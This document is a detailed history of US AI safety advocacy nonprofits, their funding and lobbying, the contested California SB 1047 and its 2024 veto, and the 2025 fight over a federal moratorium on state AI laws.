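# US AI safety advocacy groups and their opponents, 2023–2025

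## The advocacy groups and their funders

Between 2023 and 2025, a handful of small American nonprofits pressed Congress and state legislatures for binding safety rules on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. AI companies, investors and trade groups opposed them with lobbying and, from August 2025, election money. Most of the nonprofits were very new, and many of their early funders and staff came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available.

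The groups feared that a sufficiently capable AI system could help someone build a biological weapon, or could rapidly improve itself and escape human control. Some also feared that people could lose control gradually by handing more and more decisions to machines.

A group's legal form determines what it may do about such fears. A 501(c)(3), named after a section of the tax code, is a charity. Its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but it may lobby only to a limited extent and may not support or oppose candidates. A 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit and may do some election work, as long as that is not its main activity, but its donors cannot deduct their gifts. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates but may not give to them or coordinate with them.

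A super PAC must report its donors, but a 501(c)(4) need not, so a donor who wants anonymity can give to a 501(c)(4), which then passes the money to the super PAC. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* counted at least $5.5 million that reached super PACs this way through Public First Action, a group on the safety side.

### Who the groups were

Americans for Responsible Innovation has the fullest public accounts. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded it in late 2023 as a 501(c)(4). It works with both parties on a wide range of issues, including present harms, national security and emerging risks. In *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*, the group says it takes no money from for-profit corporations or from outside the United States. It lists its main supporters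 there as Inclusive Abundance Action, the Omidyar Network, Coefficient Giving and a few individuals, including its two founders, but doesn't give amounts.

One of the sums is public. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, recommended a grant of $3 million over two years for the group's general support. It later changed its name to Coefficient Giving, in late 2025.

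The group's revenue rose from about $0.5 million in 2023 to $5.24 million in 2024, according to Siviq, a site that republishes nonprofit tax data. The 2024 figure overstates the money the group had available, because at the end of that year it was still waiting for $3.1 million in pledges and grants and had about $30,000 in net assets free of donor restrictions. Open Philanthropy's grant may account for most of the outstanding money, but this is a guess because the public tax return withholds donors' names.

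Americans for Responsible Innovation spent $2.59 million in 2024 and had eight employees. Carson, its president, worked ten hours a week without pay. Doug Calidas, who ran government affairs and had been chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, earned the most, at $463,054. The group paid two outside lobbying firms a total of $467,500. Like an ordinary Washington lobbying operation, it relies on people who already know the offices they visit. In the third quarter of 2024, it reported spending $230,000 to lobby the House and Senate on AI governance generally and on one set of appropriations bills (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2024).

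Americans for Responsible Innovation's return shows a debt of $110,283 to another nonprofit, the Center for Responsible Innovation. The names and the debt suggest a close connection, although Americans for Responsible Innovation declared no related organisation. According to Siviq, the Center had revenue of $4.63 million and expenses of $0.95 million in 2024.

Sneha Revanur founded Encode, originally called Encode Justice, in July 2020, while she was in high school in California. She had just joined a successful campaign against state plans to set bail terms by algorithm, a system critics called racially biased, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'An uprising'*. By June 2024, Encode was a community of over 1,000 high school and college students, with chapters across more than 40 states and 30 countries, according to the digital rights group EFF (2024). Its early concerns were bias,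 misinformation and the health of democracy. It later took up catastrophic risk, co-sponsored California's SB 1047, and gained professional leaders in Washington and San Francisco.

The organisation incorporated as a 501(c)(4), according to *Pranav Jaganathan*, Encode Justice's profile of its finance director. Encode Justice's list of supporters, which gives no sums, includes the Omidyar Network, the Heising-Simons Foundation and the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund. Revanur said in 2023 that most of the money came from the philanthropies of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026). Encode therefore had support from outside effective altruism, and critics who treat the safety groups as a single network can miss this. It later also received grants from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned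 with extreme technological risks, and from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn largely finances.

The Secure AI Project is the most specialised of the groups and the least open about its money; it does not disclose its donors. Nick Beckstead, who had spent seven years at Open Philanthropy and later led policy at the Center for AI Safety, had founded it by early 2025, and Thomas Woodside helped build it. It drafts and promotes AI safety bills in state legislatures, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The Washington Examiner reported that Encode and the Secure AI Project used the same method in Republican states in 2026. In Nebraska, they hired the same law firm within days of each other and together spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying between January and mid-March, not counting staff time.

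Two more groups had narrower roles. Daniel Colson founded the AI Policy Institute in 2023 to poll Americans on AI and share the results with politicians and reporters. Other groups routinely cited polls of this kind to answer the charge that only a small circle of enthusiasts wanted regulation. The institute is not legally required to name its donors publicly. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco. The Action Fund's executive director, Varun Krovi, is a former congressional chief of staff. The group describes its aim as securing AI's benefits while minimising "global-scale risks", and by 2025 it was concentrating on the security of advanced chips. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported the Action Fund too.

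### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy asked Congress for more than any of these other groups, and its staff left a detailed account of how the attempt ended. The group started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had political experience. In an early announcement, it said it wanted to build "stop button for AI" capacity in the US government. It proposed a new federal authority that would monitor hardware, license advanced systems and be able to shut down frontier development in a clear emergency. Developers would face strict liability for extreme harms, so they could be held liable without proof of fault. The group openly told policymakers that it was motivated by the risk of extinction. Lightspeed Grants and private donors provided its first funding.

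Jason Green-Lowe, who joined the organisation as legislative director and later ran it, explained its reasoning in a May 2025 appeal for donations. He chose Congress because its decisions last. A new president can cancel an executive order on taking office, as happened to President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, and the federal government can override a state law, but Congress very rarely repeals its own statutes. He also thought that the safety movement had wasted an opportunity in spring 2023, when warnings from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had alarmed Congress but the movement had neither a concrete policy to offer nor a network to push for it.

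The center published a model law, the Responsible AI Act, in April 2024 and revised it a year later. Its central provision would require developers of the most advanced general-purpose systems to obtain a private audit. Some developers already hired outside evaluators, but Green-Lowe argued that these evaluators had little bargaining power, because companies did not have to hire them and could give them an early version of the model or too little time. Under the model law, a small government office with special powers to recruit technical staff would check that the audit was accurate and complete, and could block deployment if it was not satisfied. The 2025 revision relied more on private auditors and less on a federal bureaucracy, to appeal to Republicans.

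Other provisions covered problems that audits would miss. If a developer, a maker of add-on software and a user all contributed to a catastrophe, each would be liable for all the damage, so a developer could not shift liability to a partner with no money. The federal government could sue on the public's behalf, and groups of victims could sue once their tangible losses reached $1 billion. The largest data centres would have to meet minimum cybersecurity standards and know who their customers were. Wholesalers would have to report sales of 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter.

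Green-Lowe did not ask for a pause in AI development. He wrote that talking about one led to "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting", while talking about mandatory audits led to return invitations. But he acknowledged that the reporting rules would give the government a list of who held the chips and people able to understand it, both of which it would need to impose a pause later.

The center promoted all this in 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years, or about four a week. Two lobbyists covered all 535 members and some 250 committees and subcommittees, and aimed to meet with most of the staff who handled AI for half an hour each quarter. The center also ran 20 events, including one in February 2025 where 14 university teams demonstrated AI risks to staffers on Capitol Hill. Green-Lowe was startled by how many staffers had never heard that AI could pose a catastrophic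 risk.

It is unclear what the meetings achieved. According to Green-Lowe, three offices accepted the center's edits to their draft bills, for example to strengthen a safety office or protect its officials' financial independence. He would not name the offices, citing Washington etiquette, so outsiders cannot check the claim, and he was writing to raise money, which gave him every reason to present the record favorably. None of the three bills passed. The center publicly endorsed about a dozen others. It was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to develop customer checks for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA. After the center closed, a former staff member said "we don't really know" whether the work had an impact.

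By May 2025 the center had ten staff and needed at least $1.6 million a year to keep them. It had about $150,000 in reserve, enough to last until the end of that month. The appeal did not raise enough. Jakub Kraus announced in *AI Policy Weekly #77*, the last issue of the center's newsletter, that the center was closing after two years for lack of funding.

Green-Lowe's explanation is that the funders changed their minds. In 2024 several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. In 2025 the center's income fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and five other funders turned it down. He wrote that none of them offered a specific criticism of the work. They had better uses for the money, had lost faith in politics as a route to AI safety, or had heard from third parties that the center was a poor bet.

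The former staff member gives more weight to the center's own mistakes. People familiar with the funding world said the center had hired too fast and put employees in roles that did not suit them, while leaving gaps in technical expertise. Colleagues disagreed about how to pursue the mission, and two founding members left early. The former staff member still thinks funders set the bar for advocacy too high. Funders worry that a clumsy advocate can make an issue partisan or help entrench a bad law, whereas a failed research project only wastes money.

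These accounts are largely compatible. A funder who already regards lobbying as risky will take early departures and poor hires as a reason to stop, and is unlikely to tell the director so. The reputation that Green-Lowe could not explain may have been talk about his staffing. But the hiring story is second-hand, and no funder has publicly given its own account. Some funders did support advocacy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had backed the center more than once, and Open Philanthropy was funding Americans for Responsible Innovation, which made more modest requests to Congress.

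The former staff member also estimated that about $20 million a year goes to direct advocacy for AI safety. That is 2.5 percent of an assumed $800 million in total spending on AI safety, and both figures are guesses. The total could be anywhere from $400 million to $2 billion. The 2.5 percent was the best guess of one unnamed person who knows the field. Public grant lists suggested a share below 2 percent, but many grants go unreported, so the former staff member allowed for anything from 1 to 15 percent. At the extremes of both ranges, advocacy spending could be $4 million or $300 million. The known budgets do little to narrow this, since Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Policy together account for roughly $4 million a year. Even if $20 million is right, it is less than the $24 million that, by Green-Lowe's figure, Meta alone spent on lobbying in 2024.

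### The dispute over Open Philanthropy's influence

In a comment under Green-Lowe's appeal, a reader who works in government relations suggested another reason for the donors' caution. The reader said that press coverage, such as Politico's, had tied the advocacy groups to their funders, which made federal policy work a risk for any prominent donor.

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarized the findings in Fortune, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on three senators to lead on AI legislation, and each had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related subject. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed a licensing regime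 for AI and whose fellow had come straight from a job at OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security and for the two committees most involved in writing AI rules. All of this was legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits cover the pay of people who work in government.

The placements mattered more because Open Philanthropy had a stake in the outcome. It had been an early backer of OpenAI, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. Critics saw a network with personal and financial ties to the leading laboratories helping to decide what Congress worried about. The network's focus on a future catastrophe put little immediate burden on those laboratories, while rules on discrimination, privacy or copyright would have bound them at once.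 Time spent on extinction also left senators' offices less time for those issues. Even the remedy looked convenient, since a company that already has lawyers and a safety team can meet a licensing rule more easily than a newcomer can. The critics' account doesn't require anyone to have acted in bad faith, only that congressional offices short of technical knowledge got it from a single source.

Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for the 2022 cohort of its Technology Policy Fellowship. It was also the first funder of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains fellows and helps them find one- or two-year government posts. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings, shows a further $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna.

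Supporters of the programme point to the shortage of expertise in government. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* presents Horizon as a response to a government that had already struggled to keep up with social media and the gig economy. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, reports that every fellow who had finished the programme had stayed in policy or public service. That answers the suspicion that the fellowship is a revolving door into industry, but not the complaint about agenda-setting, which would, if anything, be stronger if fellows stayed in government permanently.

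Congress's later record is a better reply to the claim that the network captured its agenda, because the network got very little for its money. Kraus's list of AI-related laws passed between December 2023 and the center's closure includes the Take It Down Act, which addresses a present harm, the spread of intimate images without consent. The bill he lists that would have set up federal oversight of frontier models did not pass. Congress also produced two long reports on AI in that period, and Green-Lowe complained that the word "existential" appeared in them only in footnotes dismissing the idea. Offices may still have neglected other work, which a count of statutes cannot rule out, but it is hard to find the rules on present harms that the focus on catastrophic risk is supposed to have displaced.

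The charge of serving the AI companies is harder to settle, because both sides can use the same facts. Groups that had Open Philanthropy money or former Open Philanthropy staff later backed state bills that large AI companies fought, but Open Philanthropy declined to fund the one group that was lobbying Congress for the power to block a model's release. Some readers of Green-Lowe's appeal suspected that funders who had investments in AI companies, or friends with such investments, would always avoid an organisation that might slow those companies down. Open Philanthropy's own explanation was that it was unsure which risks would arrive, when, and what would reduce them, so it put most of its money in this field into training people and basic research rather than campaigns for particular measures. This explanation is consistent with the refusal and describes the fellowships fairly well. Training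 the people who will advise Congress is still a form of influence, whether or not they promote a particular bill.

By late 2025 the criticism was coming from the right. In November the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* discussed the Horizon fellows again, this time in connection with export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists favour. The Examiner's 2026 article on Encode and the Secure AI Project focused on their ties to liberal donors and did not mention any closeness to AI companies. The Secure AI Project replied that it supports legislators of both parties and that voters overwhelmingly want guardrails on AI, but did not say who funds it.

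## The fight over California's SB 1047 in 2024

The AI companies' first organised campaign against the safety groups took place in Washington. In 2023 several members of Congress favoured licensing, which would require developers to get the government's permission to build or release an advanced model. IBM and Meta led a loose opposing coalition that also included the chipmaker Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), some smaller start-ups and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They argued that AI was mainly a business opportunity and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. Several of them also had a commercial interest in the outcome, because IBM and Meta published models for anyone to download, which a licensing rule might have stopped, and Nvidia sold the chips.

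Lawmakers began to speak differently about AI. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, said in 2023 that he was "freaked out" by frontier models and called for regulation. A year later, as co-chair of the House task force on AI, he told Politico that fear was not enough to legislate on and that he would need to know what the threat was. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the task force, had months of conversations with IBM and its allies. In April 2024 he called licensing "the wrong path" and said his colleagues had become more realistic about the dangers.

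It is unclear how much of this the lobbyists caused. Obernolte has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and could have formed his view without IBM. Lieu was asking a question that the safety groups found hard to answer, because they were warning about models that nobody had built yet. Congress did not adopt licensing, and the main fight moved to California.

### What the bill required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In California, a bill's sponsors are outside organisations that help draft it and campaign for it, while the legislator who introduces it is called its author. The bill's three sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice. The Action Fund supplied technical knowledge and connections to scientists worried about AI. Its parent organisation had published a 2023 statement, signed by the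 heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Encode Justice brought in young activists, and late in the campaign it recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

Economic Security California Action, a progressive group, cared more about who would profit from AI than about extinction. It contributed the proposal for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and start-ups. The group argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both cloud computing and large models, according to the official analyses reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). CalCompute was popular enough that the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that opposed the bill, praised it.

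The bill applied to a model if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. The operations threshold was roughly ten times the computing used to train any model existing at the time, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a staff analysis from June. A state body could later adjust the number of operations, but only the Legislature could change the dollar figure. If the cost of 10^26 operations fell below $100 million, the bill would no longer cover a model of that size.

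Under the final version of the bill, before training a model, a developer would have to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely and write a safety and security protocol. Before release, the developer would have to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage, or something comparably grave, from causes such as biological and other weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or a model acting on its own in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

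Developers would also have to hire an outside auditor every year, publish redacted versions of the protocol and the audit, and report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have to identify any customer buying enough capacity to train a covered model. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that most of this amounted to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it. That description fits the protocol but omits the ban on release, which could have stopped a product.

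The bill would have let the Attorney General sue a developer if a model under its direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). In the spring and June versions, fines could reach 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one.

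The whistleblower clause barred developers from silencing or punishing employees who went to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. It protected employees who had reasonable cause to believe either that the company was breaking the law or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no rule. The clause was timely because in June 2024 a group of current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter saying that the companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight.

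### The summer amendments and Anthropic

The bill changed a good deal between its first committee hearing and its final passage. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes that hearing.

| | March 2024 | June 2024 | August 2024 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Same basic test |
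| Standard of safety | Rule out dangerous abilities before training, or adopt safeguards | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" to prevent critical harm |
| Statement to the state | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | Ordinary statement of compliance |
| Oversight body | New Frontier Model Division | Division under a five-member board | Nine-member board, no division |
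| Outside audits | Optional | Compulsory from 2028 | Compulsory from 2026 |

An objection from the California Chamber of Commerce led to one of these changes, which made the bill stricter. Early versions let a developer avoid most duties by certifying, before training, that its model would have no dangerous abilities. The Chamber pointed out that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The Assembly privacy committee agreed and removed the exemption, so the bill now required every developer of a covered model to assess the model's risks.

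The largest concessions came in August, in the Assembly Appropriations Committee, and Anthropic had asked for several of them. In July the company had told Wiener that it would support the bill only if he amended it. It wanted the state to abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division and to punish developers for catastrophes that their carelessness caused, instead of policing their safety plans in advance. The amendments abolished the division, removed the perjury clause, lowered the safety standard and limited penalties in cases where no harm had occurred. Cost may also have been a reason to drop the division. State officials had estimated that it and its board would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, when California expected deficits in the tens of billions.

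On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this. Anthropic never endorsed the bill outright, though newspapers often counted it as a supporter afterwards. Elon Musk, who owned the rival developer xAI, endorsed the bill a few days after Amodei's letter.

Senate analysts wrote that the Assembly's amendments "drastically narrow the requirements imposed on developers". Most opponents did not change their position. The California Chamber of Commerce welcomed the changes for open-source developers but said the bill still made the AI business too risky.

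### The opponents' case

In the spring, the official list of opponents consisted of nine trade associations. By 28 August it had well over a hundred names, mostly start-ups, and included San Francisco's mayor, London Breed. Meta, Google and OpenAI are not on the list but opposed the bill in their own letters. The list is a rough guide at best, because the Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce is listed as both a supporter and an opponent.

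Meta and Andreessen Horowitz worried most about the bill's effect on open-source models, which developers publish for anyone to run and modify. An *Open Letter* asking Newsom for a veto raised the same concern. Critics wrongly said that the shutdown rule would require developers to build a "kill switch" into models that other people had downloaded, because the June amendments expressly limited the rule to copies under the developer's control.

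The more serious version concerned modified copies. A developer remained responsible for preventing critical harm from altered versions of its model unless someone had retrained them with computing power above a set limit, initially nearly a third of the 10^26 threshold. The committee's staff doubted that developers could do this. By their estimate, based partly on leaked figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), while about 200,000 tokens of further training could begin to change a model's behaviour. A stranger could therefore undo a safeguard with very little further training and leave the original developer answerable. The bill later softened this by requiring reasonable care rather than a guarantee. But a company would still have had to think hard before publishing a model that could help to kill thousands of people if it expected the safeguards to be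 easily removed, and Wiener's side regarded that as the purpose of the bill.

The argument about start-ups was weaker. In *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha*, a16z predicted that most start-ups would have to leave for friendlier states or countries. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reported that the start-up investor Y Combinator organised a letter with more than 140 companies, some of them in healthcare and finance. Hardly any start-up could spend $100 million on a single training run, and those below the threshold would have had no new duties. Moving would not have helped either, since the bill, according to Wiener, covered any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. The bill could still have hurt start-ups indirectly if large companies stopped giving away models that start-ups built on. The venture capital industry's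 association, NVCA (2024), told the Appropriations Committee more broadly that the bill could stifle innovation and harm the state's economy.

Andreessen Horowitz also called the bill "blatant regulatory capture", arguing that large companies with many lawyers could shape its definitions. Google, Meta and OpenAI would have been the obvious beneficiaries of regulatory capture, but all three opposed the bill.

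Y Combinator's letter contained the most disputed claim of the campaign, that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse" of their software. Wiener called this categorically false. The bill did extend the crime of perjury to safety certifications, and the Senate Appropriations Committee allowed for extra costs to county jails as a result. But perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so a developer who made an honest mistake about a model would not have committed it. The March version also treated a good-faith error as compliance, provided the developer reported it promptly and stopped running the model. After August, the bill no longer exposed developers to prison even for lying to the state about safety.

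The firm similarly overstated the burden of proof, saying that developers would have to prove their models could not possibly be used for any of the listed harms. *Lies and deception*, an article attacking the firm's campaign, pointed out that the bill required reasonable assurance and explicitly stated that this did not mean certainty. In its reply to a letter of complaint from Wiener, a16z (2024) argued instead that the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's global lead in technology.

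Uncertainty about the science was a better objection. The Chamber of Progress dismissed the dangers as "speculative fiction". The House Science Committee Democrats took them more seriously, but told the speaker of the California Assembly that the tests and standards needed to carry out the bill were "significantly underdeveloped". The bill dealt with this by letting developers write their own protocols, subject to a general duty of care, instead of prescribing particular tests. This avoided writing immature tests into law, but it left companies unsure what would satisfy a court, and the California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill was too vague. The complaints about underdeveloped standards and vagueness were both reasonable, and no draft could have met both in 2024.

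The committee's Democrats also pointed to the 15 hearings they had held since 2019 in which AI risk was a major focus. Eight California Democrats in the House urged Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker, opposed it publicly. OpenAI also preferred federal rules, and trade groups warned of inconsistent state laws. Although risks to national security do seem a natural subject for the federal government, the 15 hearings had produced no law. The coalition that had fought federal licensing included companies and investors who now said the federal government should decide.

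Opposition to the bill in the legislature grew as the campaign went on. The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. On 28 August the Assembly passed a much weaker version by 48 to 16, with 15 members not voting. Jacqui Irwin, who had voted for the bill in the privacy committee, voted against it on the floor, and three other members who had backed it in committee did not vote. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day, with 29 or 30 votes in favour, depending on the account, and 9 against.

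### What the polls measured

Both sides said that Californians agreed with them. The AI Policy Institute polls people through online panels and weights the answers to resemble the electorate. It typically describes a proposal in a sentence or two and asks whether respondents support it. In its July 2024 poll of Californians, 59 percent supported and 20 percent opposed a law described as requiring safety tests of advanced AI and making developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken proper precautions. By late August, the institute found 70 percent in favour and 13 percent against. Its margins of error ranged from about four to five points.

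The sponsors' polls produced even higher figures. David Binder Research, polling for the Center for AI Safety, found that 77 percent of Californians supported requiring companies to test AI models for safety risks. The question described a principle and did not mention fines or cost, and it is hard to see why many people would object. A YouGov poll for the national parent of Economic Security California Action found 78 percent support for the bill, but it surveyed registered voters nationwide.

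The California Chamber of Commerce's poll found the opposite, with 28 percent in favour and 46 percent against. The Chamber told respondents that the bill would create a new state agency to determine how companies could develop AI, and that small start-ups could face tens of millions of dollars in fines if they disobeyed orders from "state bureaucrats". It added that such rules might drive jobs and investment out of California, and offered no argument for the bill. The size of the fines was about right for a repeat violation, but the claim that small start-ups could face them was wrong, for the reason already given.

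Supporters then worked with opponents on wording both could accept, and that poll found 62 percent in favour and 25 percent against. This is the best single figure available, and it suggests that the Chamber's wording lowered support by more than 30 points, while the institute's wording raised it only slightly. None of the polls shows how strongly people felt. Few voters could have known much about the bill before a pollster described it, so Newsom had little reason to fear they would punish him for a veto.

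### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main complaint, in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), was that it singled out models by their cost and computing power instead of their risk. Smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous, he wrote, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. He wanted rules based more firmly on evidence about where AI was heading.

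These reasons are in tension, because the first implies that the bill was too narrow in leaving out small models, and the second that it was too broad in covering models regardless of their use. Supporters found the first especially hard to believe, since none of the bill's prominent opponents had asked for small models to be included. The second is stronger if the aim is to prevent discrimination or bad medical decisions, where the harm depends on the use. It is a poor fit for the harms the bill targeted, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon is not a regulated deployer in a high-risk setting, and the model's developer may be the only party a safety rule can reach.

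The California Chamber of Commerce thanked the governor and said that the bill would have stifled innovation (CalChamber 2024). In a joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors (the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) called the veto a setback and promised further legislation. Overriding the veto would have taken a two-thirds vote in each house. In the Assembly that meant 54 votes, six more than the bill had received.

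Many supporters believed that lobbying had decided the matter, and they had some grounds. Ron Conway, a technology investor who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021, reportedly lobbied against the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, had attacked it in an article that Pelosi cited, and Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up. Newsom named Li as an adviser on AI the day he vetoed the bill. *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024) described the work of one Andreessen Horowitz partner as a "winning crusade". The veto message is better evidence than any of these connections, because Newsom's second reason is very close to what opponents had argued. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that the bill regulated the technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications", and Andreessen Horowitz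 had asked for rules on specific high-risk uses.

Yet Newsom did not adopt all of the opponents' case. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he expressly rejected the view that California should leave the subject to Washington. He had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous month. He also had his own reasons to be careful with the industry. He opened the argument in his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and a governor with national ambitions had reason to keep them there even without pressure from donors. The opposition of Pelosi and eight Democrats in Congress made a veto safe within his own party. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill also written by Wiener, which suggests that the contents of SB 1047 mattered to him as well as who opposed it. The industry's arguments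 clearly reached him, but no public evidence shows that he would have signed the bill if its opponents had been less well connected.

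## The 2025 fights over state AI laws and federal preemption

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, other state legislatures could still pass similar bills. More than 1,000 AI bills were moving through the states in 2025, according to Tene's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine*, though most dealt with present uses of AI rather than frontier models. Companies that had fought SB 1047 now turned to preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, to settle the matter in all fifty states at once.

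Developers normally release the same model everywhere. Supporters of federal preemption argued that if each state defined a dangerous model or a safety incident differently, developers would have to track every definition and in practice obey the strictest. California's legislature could then, they argued, set policy for people in Ohio, who had no vote there. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for "a single federal approach" instead of "a patchwork of state laws", in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*.

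Opponents replied that Congress had no rules to replace the state laws it would override. Policy experts made this point repeatedly, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). It was the stronger argument at the time, because a wish for uniform rules is a reason to pass a federal law, and the main proposal of 2025 would only have stopped states from enforcing theirs. For frontier models, the predicted patchwork also did not yet exist, since no state had a safety law for them in force.

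Industry had far more people in Washington than the safety groups did. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady 2026), a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, counted 3,570 people who lobbied the federal government on AI in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022. They made up about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. The US Chamber of Commerce used 91 of them, Microsoft 63 and Meta 55. Many lobbyists work for several clients, and when the study counted each pairing of lobbyist and client separately, corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the pairings.

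These figures count people who mentioned AI, self-driving vehicles or data centres in at least one filing, so they don't measure spending or how much effort went into preemption. OpenAI and Anthropic still spent much less on lobbying than Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025*. The older companies also led the push for preemption. It was the top priority for firms including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it.

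### The moratorium

House Republicans wrote a moratorium into President Trump's 2025 budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 in May. The Senate can pass a budget bill of this kind by a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes to end debate.

The Senate's Byrd rule, however, requires everything in such a bill to chiefly concern spending or revenue, and a ban on state regulation did not obviously qualify. In June the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas, tied the moratorium to federal broadband grants, so that states wanting the money would have to comply. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, called the new funding "a fig leaf" in Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. The provision stayed in the bill, but Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators who already thought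 their states had good AI laws now also worried about losing popular internet grants.

By early June, 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republicans, had urged Congress to drop the moratorium. Opponents eventually included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy. Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media also opposed it. Anthropic broke with other AI companies, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticised the moratorium in the New York Times.

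Populist Republicans distrusted the technology companies and disliked taking power from the states. Senator Josh Hawley wanted the moratorium removed. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said she would not vote for "the development of Skynet", the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films. CNN's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* (2025) reported that she threatened to oppose the whole budget bill unless the Senate removed the moratorium. The bill still had to return to the House, where it had passed by one vote, so party leaders could not ignore her.

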